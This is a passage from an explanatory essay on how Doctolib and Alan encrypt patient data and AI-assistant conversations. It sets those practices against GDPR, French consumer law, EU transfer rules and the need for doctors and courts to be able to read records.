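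Doctolib replied that it needed readable appointment data to send text reminders, and that only a few authorised employees had access, for a limited time, to help users. Reminders create the same conflict as an AI, since a company must be able to read the information it uses to provide a service. But a reminder requires a telephone number, a time and an address, and does not require the reason for the visit, which is the most sensitive part.

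Dayanikli, Holz and Lehmann (2025), in *Virtual End-to-End Encryption*, found a weakness even in the protocol for encrypting documents that Doctolib had described in a white paper and in published code. The protocol splits each user's private key between two servers and lets the user retrieve it with a password, so a patient who loses her phone does not lose her records. It was meant to keep documents confidential as long as attackers controlled no more than one of the servers. Dayanikli and colleagues showed that it did not achieve the intended security, and proposed a modification that they proved would. They worked from public information, so Doctolib's actual system may differ. Their findings still give patients a reason to ask who holds the keys when a company promises end-to-end encryption.

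Doctolib's more recent documents promise less than the 2022 announcement.

| Date | What Doctolib said about encryption |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | End-to-end encryption for personal health data |
| January 2022 | End-to-end encryption to be extended to all its products |
| July 2024 | Encryption "at rest and in transit" for personal data, in a notice about research and AI |
| February 2026 | End-to-end encryption for video consultations, "in transit only", and for the messaging service between professionals |
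| July 2026 | "Appropriate" security measures under the GDPR, with no mention of end-to-end encryption, in the patient privacy policy |

In the February 2026 contract, Doctolib describes two layers of encryption for stored health data. It applies the second layer on its own servers, so its systems can also remove it. Support staff must make a traceable request to see personal data, and each access alerts the security team. These precautions are sensible, but they restrict employees' access to the data without making it impossible. The professionals' messaging service is much closer to the 2022 promise. It keeps the encryption keys on users' phones, and Doctolib says neither the company nor its employees can ever read the messages.

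It is less clear how Doctolib now encrypts patients' documents. Its undated *Nos engagements pour garantir la confidentialité des données personnelles de nos utilisateurs* still promises end-to-end encryption for all the medical documents the company hosts. The German counterpart, *Unsere Verpflichtungen zum Schutz der persönlichen Daten unserer Nutzer:innen*, refers more loosely to end-to-end "or" server-side encryption. When the German certification body TÜV NORD (2025) certified the video service in November, it excluded the exchange of documents "via the external service provider Tanker", so Doctolib may still use Tanker's technology for some documents.

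Doctolib has made no such promise for the AI assistant. Making one would be hard while other companies' models have to read the messages.

### Alan's two chats

Alan's medical chat was end-to-end encrypted years before it included an AI. *Alan launches with Tanker the first end-to-end-encrypted medical chat* (Jacob, 2020) reports that neither Alan nor Tanker nor their suppliers could read what the chat's 115,000 users wrote to the medical team. One of Alan's general practitioners said that anything else would have been "unthinkable". Lizée and colleagues describe how Alan added Mo to the same chat service in 2024. Some patients' messages then had to reach a language model in readable form.

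Alan now protects the two kinds of conversation differently. When a member writes to the human medical team, Alan adds a layer of encryption under that team's exclusive control and says that nobody else is technically able to read the exchange. The team includes health professionals and the employees strictly necessary to run the service. This is close to the 2020 promise, although Alan does not clearly specify whether the keys are on the members' and doctors' own devices.

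When a member writes to Mo, Azure and Google Cloud process the text. Alan encrypts it in transit and at rest and keeps it in a separate part of its database. Under the November policy, a physician reviews conversations that the filter flags, whereas the March terms allowed any health professional to do so. A limited number of Alan's other staff can also open conversations to improve Mo or fix faults. They see them without the member's name, but this protects her less if she has typed it in a message. Each technical access needs a recorded purpose, and staff must delete exported copies after 30 days.

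Alan's approach is reasonable, since a service can't correct an AI's mistakes if nobody is allowed to see them. But both chats are in the same app, and a member who knows that other staff can't read conversations with doctors could assume the same about Mo. Alan could prevent this with one sentence on the screen where members choose between the two chats.

### Whether the law demands end-to-end encryption

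Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to choose security measures that suit the risk, taking account of the available technology and its cost. It names encryption as one example but does not specify the kind. It also requires them to keep data available and to be able to restore access to it after an incident, which is harder if a patient has lost the only key.

No French health rule appears to require end-to-end encryption for a patient's written conversation with a doctor or an AI. HDS certification does not require it, and medical secrecy rules determine who may learn confidential information without specifying where encryption keys must be kept. Germany requires it for video consultations within its public health insurance system.

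An operator could still breach Article 32 if it left messages readable for longer than the service needed. Once the AI has answered and any review is over, the operator could encrypt the conversation with a key that only the patient and the medical team hold. Mo could ask the patient to decrypt it if she came back with the same problem. The CNIL could reasonably ask why an operator had not done this, especially if it kept conversations for years. If thieves take encrypted data that they cannot read, Article 34 also generally exempts the operator from telling every patient about the theft.

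Health law does not require end-to-end encryption, but a company that promises it can be bound by that promise. Under Article L121-2 of the Consumer Code, a false statement about a service's main characteristics is a misleading commercial practice if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Someone deciding whether to tell an app about an abortion or a psychiatric illness would probably care whether the company's staff could read the message. The Code also requires digital services to match their contract and to offer the security that users can reasonably expect given the company's public statements. This applies even to many services that users get by providing personal data instead of money. The EU directive behind these conformity rules excludes healthcare, but an operator that says it only gives information would have trouble relying on that exclusion.

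A patient's case would depend on the wording and date of the promise. In June 2020, Doctolib described how its service already worked, and a court could check that description against the facts. The 2022 announcement was largely about the future, and a patient who starts using the assistant in 2027 will have a current policy that names the AI suppliers, so she would probably fail if she relied on the announcement alone. A patient who uploaded documents in 2022 because of those statements would have a better case if Doctolib later weakened the documents' protection without telling her.

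### Foreign access and who holds the key

Encryption can also keep data from a foreign government, but only if the company ordered to hand over the data cannot read them. In its June 2021 recommendations on international transfers, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, considered encryption effective when a foreign supplier only stores the data and the keys remain under the control of the European company or someone it trusts in Europe. The Board could not envisage any effective technical measure for cases where a cloud supplier needs the data unencrypted and its country's authorities have excessive powers of access.

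An AI model that answers patients needs their data in the clear. Encrypting a message in transit and in storage does not protect it while the model processes it. The Board was writing about transfers outside Europe, however, and Alan and Doctolib say their assistants' data stay in the EU. The Data Privacy Framework also currently allows transfers to participating American companies without such extra measures. If the Court of Justice struck down the framework, the Board's view would become much more important. The Board would then also have to consider whether using sealed hardware counts as giving the supplier data in the clear.

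Doctolib stores its data with AWS and keeps an encryption key with Atos, a French company. If American authorities ordered AWS to hand over a stored disk, AWS would have only encrypted data. But when a patient asks the assistant a question, Doctolib's software has to decrypt any medical history it uses and send the text to one of Doctolib's model suppliers. Keeping the key in France therefore protects a patient's stored records better than it protects the questions she asks the assistant.

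That limits how much Doctolib can rely on the Conseil d'État's order of 12 March 2021 about vaccination appointments. The platform handled nearly 90% of access to vaccination centres, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale. The judge took the risk of US surveillance seriously, even though a Luxembourg subsidiary of AWS held the data in France and Germany, but found the protection sufficient. The judge relied on the key held in France and on AWS's contract, which required it to challenge any general request from a foreign authority or any request that did not comply with EU law.

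The judge ruled in an urgent procedure that allows intervention only against a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a fundamental freedom. The order therefore does not establish that AWS is suitable for all health data.

### Records that someone must be able to read

Perfect secrecy from the operator would conflict with several protections for patients. A doctor cannot review a reply without reading it. A manufacturer cannot investigate a missed clot, or tell the ANSM what happened, without a readable copy of the messages. Technical data, such as the time, the model's version and the filter's decision, could partly meet the AI Act's logging duties. Those data would show that the filter had cleared a reply, but not what advice the reply gave, such as "stretch and rest".

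These duties require someone to have access to conversations, but not everyone at the company. An operator could run both the assistant and its safety filter in sealed hardware. If the filter flagged a reply, the software would encrypt the conversation for the medical team and send it to them. It could do the same with a random sample of conversations. Doctors could then correct mistakes without engineers or the insurance department having access. Engineers would have to look for faults using invented conversations or real ones that patients had agreed to share. This would slow improvements to Mo, and the operator would have to tell patients before they started that a doctor might read what they wrote.

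Evidence for a court is harder to secure. If the woman with the embolism has the only readable copy on her phone, she can show it to her lawyer, but the operator may claim that she altered it. To guard against this, the operator could store a digital fingerprint of each message, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone edits a word. The fingerprint would confirm that her copy was genuine without revealing its contents. But if she lost the phone, neither side could prove what the AI had told her, and a judge who ordered the operator to hand over its records would receive unreadable text.

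Operators currently have very different rules for keeping messages. Doctolib's messaging service for professionals deletes messages after 30 days unless a user chooses to keep the conversation. Alan lets members delete messages to Mo from the app but keeps a secure archive until the time limit for legal claims has passed. A member who regrets telling Mo about her drinking cannot have Alan's copy erased immediately, but the archive may be her best evidence if Mo gave her dangerous advice in the same conversation.
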